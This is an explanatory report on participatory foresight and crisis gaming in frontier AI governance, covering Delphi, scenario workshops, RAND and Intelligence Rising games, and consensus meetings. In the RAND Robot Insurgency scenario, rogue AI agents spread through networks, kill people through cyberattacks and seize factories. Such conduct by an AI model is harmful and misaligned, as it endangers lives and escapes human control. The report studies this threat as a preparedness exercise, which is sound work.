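# Participatory foresight and shared visions in the governance of frontier AI

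## What participatory foresight is and why it is used on frontier AI

Foresight is organised thinking about several possible futures to inform present choices. It is participatory when people with different stakes in the outcome do that thinking together, instead of reading analysts' conclusions. On frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the participants usually come from government, civil society and the companies that build the models. A convenor, such as a ministry, an international organisation or a think tank, sets the question, invites the participants and writes the report.

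Foresight is a systematic way of using ideas about the future to prepare for change, according to *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. On this account, foresight aims to widen the range of developments that policymakers consider, rather than to "get the future right". Forecasting has the narrower aim of saying what will happen, or how likely it is. Unlike foresight, a forecast can be scored against later events.

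*Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) applies to AI a distinction from earlier research on scenarios between three questions: what will happen, what can happen, and how to reach a specific target. Forecasting addresses the first question, and most foresight addresses one of the other two. In practice the two overlap, since Perset and colleagues count expert surveys about AI timelines among foresight methods, and one of the oldest foresight methods began as an attempt to predict.

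### From expert panels to "wiring up"

In the Delphi method, researchers question a panel anonymously over several rounds. Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces it to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, tested how well groups of experts could predict. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, wrote that its purpose was to find the most reliable consensus of a group. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that panellists' answers usually converged over successive rounds, mostly between the first and the second, and that accuracy rose with repetition wherever the researchers could check it.

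RAND also published a harsh critique of the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which examined how Delphi studies chose their experts, designed their questions and interpreted their results, and concluded that the technique was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Panellists may converge because they learn from one another, or because they can see where the middle of the group lies and move towards it. The spread of answers narrows in both cases, so the narrowing alone does not reveal the reason. The same problem affects any exercise that reports a consensus.

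Delphi fell out of favour in most countries after Sackman's attack, but not in Japan, which has run national Delphi surveys every five years since 1970, according to Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024) in *Foresight*. Germany repeated the Japanese exercise at the start of the 1990s, the United Kingdom, France and South Korea followed, and national technology foresight programmes spread around the world. These programmes mainly set research priorities. Many used the definition that Ben Martin, a British science-policy researcher, gave in 1995. He described foresight as a systematic attempt to look into the longer-term future of science, technology, the economy and society, in order to identify the research areas and emerging technologies "likely to yield the greatest economic and social benefits".

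A list of priorities is useful only if someone acts on it. The British programme published its results in 1995. Physics World reported in 1998 that, by the start of 1997, public and private bodies had committed more than £350 million to initiatives that matched the programme's priorities. Little of that was new money, and programme officials admitted that much of the findings' potential remained unused.

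*Technology foresight for wiring up the national innovation system*, a 1999 article by Martin and Johnston, gave a different justification for foresight. It compared the programmes of Britain, Australia and New Zealand and proposed that foresight is valuable because it connects the researchers, companies and officials who make a country's innovation system work. On this view, the contacts and common aims that form during an exercise are a main product and may matter more than the written report.

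Cuhls and colleagues trace the case for including more than experts to a 1975 work by the German researcher Jochem. He argued that wider groups notice side effects that experts miss, that groups differ in how they expect a technology to develop, and that participation can help settle disputed judgements. Citizens' groups and town planners were holding participatory "future workshops" in the 1980s, but Germany's research ministry only tried to build a national programme from the bottom up, with workshops of mixed participants, in the early 2000s. Cuhls and colleagues now credit participatory foresight with building trust and increasing commitment to joint action. Most of them practise foresight themselves, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, and evaluations of the national programmes have only partly tested these claims. Counting such benefits also makes it harder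 to show that an exercise failed, because its organisers can point to the contacts people made even if nobody reads the report.

### The main methods

In a Delphi study, the organisers send a questionnaire to a panel, summarise the answers without names, and ask again so that members can revise their opinions after reading the summary. Dalkey expresses the group's final view as a statistic. The members need not meet, so nobody can dominate by rank or force of personality, but they also form few of the contacts that Martin and Johnston had in mind.

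In a scenario workshop, people write or discuss scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures used to test choices. Participants usually look for the factors that are both most important and most uncertain, and combine them into a few coherent stories. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of scenarios for British policymakers. Its first version, developed in 2023 with input from more than 70 experts, used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which makes 2⁵ or 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the final five.

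In visioning, participants describe the future they would like to live in, often guided by principles such as well-being or sustainability, and look for a description they can all accept. Backcasting starts from such a future and works backwards to the steps needed now. In the Government Office for Science's version, officials also sort those steps into what the government controls and what it can only influence.

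A tabletop exercise is a discussion game in which participants play decision-makers facing a crisis, such as the theft of a powerful AI model. It belongs more to the tradition of war games than to that of planning workshops, and it is not among the twelve tools in the Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit*. But the reasoning behind it is as old as Delphi. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* quotes a 1967 paper in which Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, argued that a player who meets intelligent opposition in a simulated conflict has to consider aspects of the situation that a specialist would normally ignore.

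### The parties and their interests

Developers, the companies that build frontier models, bring knowledge that nobody else has about what their unreleased models can do, how those models performed in testing, and what the company plans to build next. They also make many of the decisions that everyone else can only react to. They want freedom to build and sell, predictable rules, and some assurance that competitors will have to follow the same rules. Some of their staff may also want outside limits that no company would accept unless its rivals did too.

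Officials bring legal authority, public money and experience of how rules work once people start to evade them. They want early warning and policies that will still work if something unexpected happens. But they rarely all want the same outcome, and a regulator may want a different one from a trade ministry. Thirteen government bodies, from the Treasury to the Ministry of Defence, contributed to workshops for a single document, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which warns of serious, potentially existential harm and also describes the opportunity for British businesses as substantial.

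Civil society covers organisations outside government and business, such as unions, charities, faith groups and campaign groups. Their members know what happens when an employer or a benefits office starts to use an AI system, and their support or opposition affects whether the public accepts a policy. Their aims range from protecting jobs to halting AI development, but most would like to help choose the questions as well as comment on the answers.

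Some evidence suggests that different groups raise different concerns. Kieslich and colleagues asked news consumers, technology developers and content creators in the EU to each write a short story, set five years ahead, about harm from generative AI in the news. They analysed 119 responses and found that the groups stressed different effects. However, the researchers had told each group to build its story around a different kind of main character, which may account for part of the contrast. The respondents also wrote alone, so the study supports asking a wide range of people but cannot show what happens when they have to work together.

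### Why frontier AI invites foresight

AI capabilities change faster than the rules that govern them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that frontier models can complete on their own about half the time. According to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, this length rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026. The OECD's AI Principles, which many governments use as a basis for policy, date from 2019 and were updated in May 2024. Officials who wait for a capability to appear before thinking about it will probably regulate the previous generation of models. Foresight lets them test draft rules against systems that do not exist yet.

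Rapid change in AI also makes scenarios go out of date quickly. The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026 with a set whose evidence base it had entirely rewritten. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on its scenario set *Advanced AI Possible Futures* from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to update its drafts along the way. It concedes that rapid feedback loops complicate traditional foresight tools. The uncertainties behind the scenarios seem to last longer. When the British team reviewed its five critical uncertainties after nearly three years, it kept them with small adjustments and split off a sixth, on the displacement of labour. Foresight exercises may therefore stay useful for longer if they give officials good questions, and people to contact when the answers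 change, rather than a story about 2030.

Participatory foresight also appeals to governments because it gives them access to knowledge they lack. A few large companies dominate frontier development, and the Government Office for Science expects the market to stay highly concentrated towards 2030. This creates an information asymmetry, in which the companies know relevant facts that others cannot see or check. A ministry planning for the next generation of models therefore has good reason to invite the people building it, although they also have more money at stake in the ministry's conclusions than any other participant.

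### Foresight in the OECD's framework

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) shows where such exercises fit in policymaking. Anticipatory governance means preparing for a technology's effects while there is still time to shape them. The framework is general, non-binding guidance with five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence (usable knowledge about where a technology may go), stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Foresight appears under strategic intelligence, alongside technology assessment and horizon scanning (the search for early signs of change). Participation appears mainly under stakeholder engagement, where the OECD warns that vocal vested interests may dominate.

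Participatory foresight tries to gather intelligence and engage people in the same meeting, but these aims require different participants. Good intelligence on frontier AI requires the best-informed people, many of whom work for developers, while the people the technology will affect, who are needed for good engagement, have mostly never seen an unreleased model. The OECD sensibly wants the whole system of technology appraisal to include stakeholders and the public, but a convenor with thirty places still has to decide whom to invite.

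Perset and colleagues apply the framework to AI, drawing mostly on the OECD's own activities. Their main example is an expert group on AI futures. Since July 2023, the group has used a literature review, expert discussions and public engagement to identify 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and then to set priorities among them. Perset and colleagues also distinguish between informing people, consulting them, and collaborating with them by sharing decisions. In a consultation, the organiser normally keeps the final say. Many foresight exercises feel like collaboration to participants but work like consultation once the convenor writes up the results. Perset and colleagues advise consulting citizens only where their input can still influence the decision.

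### What a group can share

Convenors often hope for a shared vision, but the phrase can mean agreements of very different strength. In a hypothetical case, a developer, an energy regulator and a union of grid engineers spend two days discussing AI systems that could run a national electricity network.

A developer and a union might both find it plausible that by 2029 an AI system could be balancing supply and demand on a power grid, and that a fault in it could black out a city before any engineer understood the cause. They could still disagree about whether to allow such a system at all.

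They might agree that engineers should be able to take back control within five minutes, even if that makes electricity slightly more expensive. The group would then have a common aim, though nobody would have committed to paying for it.

Or they might agree on what each party will do. For example, the developer will give the regulator its test results sixty days before the system goes live, the regulator will respond within thirty days, and the union will run a takeover drill for its members twice a year. The parties do not need a common aim to make this kind of agreement, since each may sign for its own reasons.

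Delphi studies and scenario workshops mostly produce agreement about what may happen, and visioning mostly produces agreement about what is wanted. Backcasting identifies steps towards a chosen future, but a roadmap commits nobody until the parties named in it accept their steps. These outcomes are easy to confuse. The Government Office for Science hopes that its scenarios will become a "shared baseline" across government, which concerns what may happen, and it also lists a "shared 2030 vision" as the output of backcasting, which concerns what the government wants. A convenor who announces that participants reached a shared vision could mean that they agree on what may happen, that they agree on what they want, or that they have committed to act.

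How much participatory foresight exercises can add to the governance of frontier AI depends on three questions. The first is whether they produce shared visions, how strong those visions are, and whether participants leave with contacts and trust they lacked before. The second is whether a group can reason usefully about a technology when the developers at the table know things that the others cannot see or check. The third is whose vision of the future the group describes if a developer can send well-briefed staff to every meeting while a small charity can spare nobody or is never invited, and why those who were absent should accept that vision.

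## How an exercise is run, from scenario to report

Before a tabletop exercise begins, a convenor chooses the question, a designer writes the crisis, and someone assigns the players roles such as president or head of an AI company. After the game, someone decides which parts of the discussion to publish. Two teams have described their frontier AI games in enough detail to follow these steps, although in both cases the people who ran the games also wrote the accounts.

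In the game Intelligence Rising, states and companies compete to build advanced AI. The idea came from a three-person role-play that the researcher Shahar Avin joined in Oxford in 2017, according to the *Intelligence Rising* web page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Avin and others began developing their own version in 2018, at first without fixed rules. They wrote a structured version at a five-day workshop in 2019 and moved it online in 2020. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games that three of its four authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

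RAND, where the Delphi method began, runs a series of crisis games called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios around the time the first report was published, in October 2025. The total is now in the hundreds, according to the web page of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI.

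### Choosing the question

The convenor's choice of question largely determines what the report can contain. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to handle mainly with rules made in advance, and that policy will more likely develop through crises. RAND therefore uses its games to learn what players needed to find out, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks (response plans prepared in advance) they wanted written. These questions are sensible for an emergency planner, but people who have just spent two hours in a simulated disaster will nearly always wish for more capabilities, and the planner can't tell from their list which items would be worth the cost.

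Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game. CSER's first stated purpose for it is to make "radically transformative AI" and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy teams in governments and companies. The term means AI that would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. CSER also wants to study how players think about such futures. The two aims conflict somewhat, because a designer who wants players to take a danger seriously has a reason to make it occur in the game.

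### Writing the scenario

In RAND's *Gaming and Public Policy* (2016), David Shlapak, then codirector of RAND's gaming centre, recalls that as a young analyst he explained a string of ideas for the next day's play to a senior colleague, Carl Builder. Builder asked, "Very good, David, but what's the problem?" Shlapak concluded that a game depends above all on the problem its designers put to the players.

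RAND sets its AGI crises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics and technology otherwise look much as they do today. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible, have spread through networks worldwide, and have begun to take over factories. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into" the loss of control because the possible harm is so large, although nobody knows how such an event would unfold.

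The designers of Intelligence Rising wrote rules for how the game's world develops instead of a scripted plot. A "technology tree" shows which advances in AI lead to which others, over four levels that end with radically transformative AI. Some advances bring "concerns", such as the harms of a new product, which players can try to reduce. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts so that players would consider that it might outpace their expectations. By 2024, the game's pace had proved closer to reality than the forecasts.

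### Assigning the roles

Each game of Intelligence Rising has four main teams, usually of two or three people. Two play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Tencent. The designers tried adding other kinds of teams in early versions, but found that a team with no advanced AI research and no direct authority over it could do little and rarely changed the outcome. The same may be true in the real world, but the rules measure a team by its budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, so a union or a court, which influences events in other ways, could do little in the game.

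In RAND's standard format, 10 to 16 players play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but do not have to imitate anyone who has held it. The committee has no seat for an AI company, so companies that matter to the scenario appear only in the briefing, and players cannot question them.

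### Playing the turns

A turn in Intelligence Rising covers two years. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among the branches of the technology tree. Teams commit before they know what the others have chosen, and may keep some choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using the teams' scores, personal judgement and dice. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress. A session lasts about four hours and covers ten to fourteen years. It usually continues until at least one team builds radically transformative AI. Another roll then helps determine whether the system is safe.

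RAND's games last two hours and have two turns. Each turn begins with an expert briefing, after which the players ask questions, discuss objectives and options, and agree on advice for the president. RAND writes the second turn in advance, so the players' advice in the first turn does not change it. In the classification that Gruetzemacher and colleagues use, this format is closer to a "decision game", in which answers only inform the discussion, than to a tabletop exercise in which someone rules on the consequences of each move.

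Because the script is fixed, every group faces nearly the same crisis, and RAND can compare their reactions. Players also don't need to prepare, which makes it easier to recruit busy people. But they never find out whether their plan would have worked, and nobody in the room is trying to defeat it. Helmer argued that intelligent opposition forces players to consider what they would normally ignore, an argument that supports games like Intelligence Rising more than it supports this format.

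### Debriefing and writing the report

At the end of a RAND game, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first response, and some groups work backward from the crisis to steps that might have prevented it (backcasting). Notetakers record the needs players state and those their discussion implies, though identifying implied needs depends on the notetaker's interpretation. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs and decide what to report as a common finding.

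The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising relied more on memory. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but completed it for only 17 of the 43. For the study, their co-author Alexander Saeri, who had facilitated none of the games, gave each of them the forms from their own sessions. Each facilitator then separately listed what decision-makers most need to know, which patterns had recurred, and how their own views had changed. Saeri led a final session in which the three sorted their answers into groups and discussed them. Writing the lists separately, like answering Delphi's anonymous questionnaires, kept the facilitators from repeating one another. Still, they had designed the game together and exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers would be.

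### Racing, agreements and theft in Intelligence Rising

When teams did their research in public, the companies almost always began to race. They recruited each other's researchers and put most of their effort into advancing capabilities. They spent a good deal of time telling governments how important safety was, while giving it low priority in their own research. Often, more than one team reached radically transformative AI on the final turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind, usually a government and a company from the same country, launched an attack to stop the leader.

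Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In these games the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with significant research capacity defected. How easily a team could cheat depended on how much effort the parties had put into verification. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict checks, though even then the ending usually depended on a dice roll.

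Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Players who thought they were winning often learned near the end that a rival had copied their work. When one side led in hacking and the other in AI research, cyber power tended to decide the game, because the side that led in hacking could steal what the other had built. The facilitators concluded that such theft is one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race.

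### What RAND's players asked for

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game about a race with China. Players first hear that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading US company says it has already reached AGI and wants direct government support. The players wanted a way to check such claims, and they disagreed about what to do if the claims were true. Those most worried about falling behind China favoured speeding up American development or slowing down China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

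RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, beginning in spring 2025. The players' preferred response depended on who they thought had launched the attack. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They doubted that the government could do both, so they asked for faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

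RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games' scenario, China uses an information campaign to exploit Americans' anger about job losses and AI safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak. They also warned that state and local officials could face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies. They thought the campaign worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because its messages were convincing.

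RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) covers an economic crisis scenario and a business and civil society scenario, which moved away from war and cyberattack. It draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. The players included business and civil-society leaders, former officials and policy researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. They warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining programmes could help them, and that income tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose. They also repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate frontier systems independently instead of relying on what developers report. It summarised the notes from these games with an internal AI tool and reviewed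 the summaries for accuracy.

Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, drew on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier literature to propose roles for people outside government. For example, insurers and large customers could demand safety measures before doing business with a developer, and unions and employers could plan for changes in work. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players discussed the public mainly as a possible source of panic, or as people trying to defend themselves against the AI. The crisis and the participants were both different, so it is hard to know which explains the contrast, though a group asked to play the cabinet will naturally look for things a cabinet can do.

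### Who played, and in whose place

Four of the 43 Intelligence Rising games took place at AI companies. Most of the others were for students, training courses, charities, think tanks and academic groups. Two were for insurance companies, and five took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI risk. The facilitators' list has no category for government clients. Many players knew the subject, and in at least ten games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, but most of the people playing presidents and chief executives had never held those jobs.

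RAND had better access to government. Its published profile of the Robot Insurgency players adds up to 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of 12 included only one current or former official and nine junior analysts, while another consisted entirely of current and former officials. The profile has no category for AI company staff. For Societal Warfare, RAND lists former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND Europe exercises in which serving senior officials played cabinet members.

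Suppose a former trade official plays the head of a leading lab, and the player representing the government asks for a three-month delay before a new model goes on sale. The former official has probably negotiated with companies and can argue convincingly about competition. But a real chief executive would also know how the model had performed in testing, what the delay would cost, and which researchers might resign over the decision. The stand-in has to invent these facts or do without them. The stand-in also has no investors to answer to, so faces no real consequences for agreeing or refusing. The game therefore shows how a former official thinks a lab behaves. This is useful because such beliefs influence real policy, but it is weak evidence of how labs actually behave.

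A stand-in may be more candid, however. A serving executive would get into trouble for telling regulators that the company would cut corners on safety in a close race, but someone playing that executive can show how it might happen.

The Intelligence Rising facilitators saw that players had difficulty with unfamiliar roles. The players came mainly from Europe and North America and were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, and the facilitators could not tell whether the confident portrayals were also accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams playing China usually acted more consistently than US teams to reduce catastrophic risk, and write that they have become more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement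 protects the autonomy of Western states. But none of the in-person games took place in China, so this result shows how mostly Western players imagined the Chinese government and is not evidence of how that government would behave.

### How much the author decides

In about a third of the most recent Intelligence Rising games in the study, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. That share depends on the rules, the dice and who played China, so it is not an estimate of the real chance of invasion. Another hundred games would only measure the share more precisely. Girven describes the goal of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND also hopes to study larger numbers of runs to judge which policies are best, but many runs of one script can only show which policies its players tend to prefer.

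A scenario's designer can also build in its conclusion. One of the five lessons the Intelligence Rising facilitators most want to pass on is that governments will keep struggling with the previous generation of AI unless they control the pace of development or invest in anticipating what comes next. But the facilitators say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the games are not independent evidence for that lesson. They do support the narrower point that players who had the chance to act early usually did not take it.

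Other findings have the same weakness. The facilitators report that China nationalises companies more easily than the United States does, but their rules put extra obstacles in the American team's way. They also found that players in government teams struggled to think of inventive policies, but those players may have needed a list of options. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on recent AI governance research, and the 43 games in the study don't include any that used it. RAND's players asked for better ways to trace an attack after RAND had withheld the attacker's identity, and for ways to verify AGI after a fictional company had claimed to have it.

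Some results are harder to trace back to the author. In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator explicitly offered teams the choice to delay their most advanced system for safety reasons. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players arrived worried about AI safety and had argued for it in their roles. Concern about safety was not enough to make these players delay, but the rules for winning rewarded speed, so the result does not show that a real company would do the same.

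RAND's players also noticed that their best response to a Chinese attack would undermine their best response to a rogue AI. Players can find such a conflict in a single game, and officials can then check whether it exists outside the game. Finding these conflicts is probably the best use of such exercises, because it does not depend on whether the scenario is likely or the players are typical.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising acknowledge several limitations. They recruited new facilitators through professional networks, and the three who supplied the evidence are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They also designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. Their players were mostly young, educated and fairly affluent. The game focuses on large companies and leaves out the start-ups that were producing many of the best AI systems by 2024.

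The facilitators still think the method conveys how large and fast the changes from AI could be better than abstract discussion does. In their experience, playing through a concrete path from the present to a very different future can change people's minds substantially, and it lets professionals discuss ideas that might otherwise seem too speculative for work. Playing a rival helps people understand its motives, and watching a careful plan fail because of someone else's choices teaches humility. Shlapak makes a similar case for games on sharply disputed subjects, because games let people safely explore the consequences of their positions. The facilitators describe their observations of players as impressions, and they planned a separate study with surveys and interviews to test them. Such a study would need to determine whether players had learned something true about AI or only absorbed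 the designers' assumptions.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to build their own AI games and compare the results. That would help more than repeating the same game with new players, because a repeated game keeps its author's assumptions. A convenor can also change one fact and keep the rest of the script. In Robot Insurgency, for example, RAND could tell half the groups at the start that a rogue AI was responsible. If those groups still made better tracing of attacks a priority, it would be less likely that they did so because RAND had written a mystery into the first turn.

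## How participants reach a shared vision and how much it commits them to

RAND's crisis games and Intelligence Rising are better at exposing conflicts than at settling them, and their players rarely have to agree on anything afterwards. Convenors who want a shared vision usually work differently. Some give participants scenarios, ask them to work back to what should happen now, and take a vote. Others bring the parties together in private and redraft a text until they all find it acceptable. People from frontier AI developers took part in a prominent example of each method in 2026.

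### Voting on proposals for two futures

On 29 and 30 July 2026, 46 people met in Washington, D.C. to discuss what AI could do to jobs and incomes. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies together with civil society, convened the meeting with the Windfall Trust, which works on how to share the wealth that AI may create. According to Partnership on AI's own account, *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026), about a third of the participants had ties to industry, including frontier labs. Most of the others came from unions and civil society organisations, and several guests worked for international and development institutions.

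The convenors gave participants two scenarios for 2030, based partly on OECD modelling of how AI capabilities might develop. *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026), which Partnership on AI posted just before the workshop, describes both. In the "Slow" scenario, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly, and mostly affects knowledge work. More people get fewer hours than they want or live from contract to contract, but headline unemployment doesn't rise enough to make governments respond. In the "Fast" scenario, AI improves faster than it does today, robots improve too, and jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Most of the gains go to people who own assets, long before tax and welfare systems can adapt.

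Participants then worked backwards from 2030 to look for "no-regrets" actions, steps worth starting in 2026 whichever future arrives. Partnership on AI had prepared a starter list of proposals on subjects such as taxation, public investment and worker power. Small groups, some discussing the United States and others the wider world, revised and expanded the list. Participants then voted for the proposals they found most promising.

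In the US discussions, participants favoured taxing AI wealth through capital gains and corporate taxes, extending collective bargaining to more workers, making unemployment insurance more generous, and expanding training through community colleges and apprenticeships. They also wanted public services that do not depend on having a job, and proposed building these on Medicare and Social Security because the "Fast" scenario might leave no time to set up new programmes. The global groups favoured open-source models trained on local data, worker protections in public purchasing rules, a say for workers in how AI is developed and used, and better data on how AI is affecting jobs.

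This is an ambitious list for a meeting that included frontier labs, but if about 15 of the 46 participants came from industry, a proposal could win two-thirds of the votes without any from a company. Partnership on AI's summary does not break the votes down by sector, so we can't tell whether anyone from a lab supports wider collective bargaining. Some voters had also served on the steering committee that advised on the scenarios and draft proposals, so support for items already on the list is weaker evidence than support for items participants added.

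Participants often disagreed once a proposal had to specify how it would work. They agreed that governments should capture some of the wealth from AI, but not on how to do it. Some people in the US groups opposed governments owning stakes in leading AI companies, and the global groups were wary of loans for countries already heavily in debt. The global groups objected most strongly to a proposal to pause AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) already in use while their effects were reviewed. Opponents preferred to deal with the risks before release, through design choices and regulation.

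Participants in the two tracks also disagreed about training. US participants generally prioritized it in both scenarios, while global participants tended to think it mattered most in the "Slow" scenario and leaned towards public investment and social protection in the "Fast" one. The global participants probably have the better argument, because a two-year course is little help to someone if AI can do the new job within a year.

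Many participants felt uneasy that the proposals might be too small for the disruption in the "Fast" scenario. Partnership on AI treats this discomfort as a finding, but the convenors' question may have caused some of it. An action has to make sense in both futures to count as no-regrets, and this test tends to remove the largest measures and leave proposals sized for the milder future. For example, replacing most wages with public payments might be necessary if half of all jobs vanished, but it would be very hard to justify if people had only lost some of their hours.

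Some groups proposed getting round this problem with trigger points that would automatically start a stronger response, such as expanded unemployment insurance, once conditions became bad enough. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. Choosing the trigger would also be difficult, since one tied to the unemployment rate might never go off in the "Slow" scenario, where the harm is lost hours and unstable pay. But the participants disagreed sharply about how likely each scenario was, and a trigger has the advantage that people can agree on a drastic measure without agreeing on how likely the disaster is.

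The workshop's participants therefore agreed only weakly about what may happen, accepting both futures as worth planning for, and partly about what they wanted. Nobody promised to do anything, and Partnership on AI calls the votes a snapshot rather than final recommendations. Most of the US proposals would also need legislation, so neither a lab nor a union could have carried them out alone.

### The search for consensus at Ashby

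Fathom, an American non-profit that takes no money from corporations, has relied more on its own judgement of what participants agree on. In January 2025 it brought 180 leaders from government, business, academia and civil society to Middleburg, Virginia, for the Ashby Workshops. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2025) aims to identify areas of consensus and presents them under the title "Toward a Wide Middle Way". Fathom found the strongest consensus that the United States must lead the world in AI and that society needs programmes in AI literacy and education.

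Few people anywhere would vote against education, but the agreement on American leadership depended more on who was invited. A meeting of the same professions in Paris or Nairobi would have been very unlikely to reach it. Participants also broadened the meaning of leadership to cover governance and society's ability to adapt, as well as capabilities, which allowed people who wanted faster development and people who wanted stronger safeguards to support the same goal.

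As in Washington, agreement weakened when guests discussed methods. They agreed that the country needed more AI talent, but not on whether to start with immigration reform or with training Americans. They wanted easier permits for energy projects but were unsure how to divide the reform between the states and the federal government. But they supported some specific ideas, including having third parties evaluate frontier models in secure test facilities. Fathom reports that "many if not most" favoured guardrails and testing requirements, introduced in advance, for the most extreme risks. It gives no count, so it is unclear whether this was a majority.

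The 2026 workshops lasted three days and added scenario exercises and tabletop simulations. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a discussion between former White House AI officials from the Biden and Trump administrations, who agreed on the stakes but not on how much risk to accept. One thought the evidence of continued progress justified early measures such as export controls, while the other wanted policy to stay flexible because the technology could still develop in several ways. In a simulated negotiation with China, players found that they could not bargain abroad until they had a unified vision at home. Guests in 2025 had strongly supported a general wish to lead the world, but such a wish evidently does not settle what a negotiator should offer or refuse.

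Another exercise asked participants to respond to a scenario in which AI could replace every job by 2030. According to Fathom, they arrived thinking about unemployment insurance, a universal basic income and retraining, and left asking what human participation in the economy is for. Fathom suggests this change may be the exercise's most important insight. The Washington participants also considered a future of rapid job losses, but they had a list of proposals to work from and ended with a list of programmes. The format of an exercise can therefore determine whether people discuss policies or the purpose of taking part in the economy, regardless of what they believe.

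Fathom's 2026 brief ends by recommending, among other things, a system of independent organisations to verify that AI products are safe. One group had designed a similar body to rate AI products for children, but the brief does not make clear which recommendations came from participants and which from Fathom. Guests at the 2025 meeting broadly agreed about what they wanted. In 2026, participants agreed mostly about which problems were urgent, and Fathom concluded that, on the subject of work, "no one agrees on what's coming".

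### Private drafting and the Dumfries House Principles

On 17 September 2026, King Charles III hosted a meeting about AI at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. About 60 people from the technology industry attended, according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*. NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026) names guests including Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti and the British AI minister. Buckingham Palace said that China had a representative there but gave no details. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that the participants made no commitments that day.

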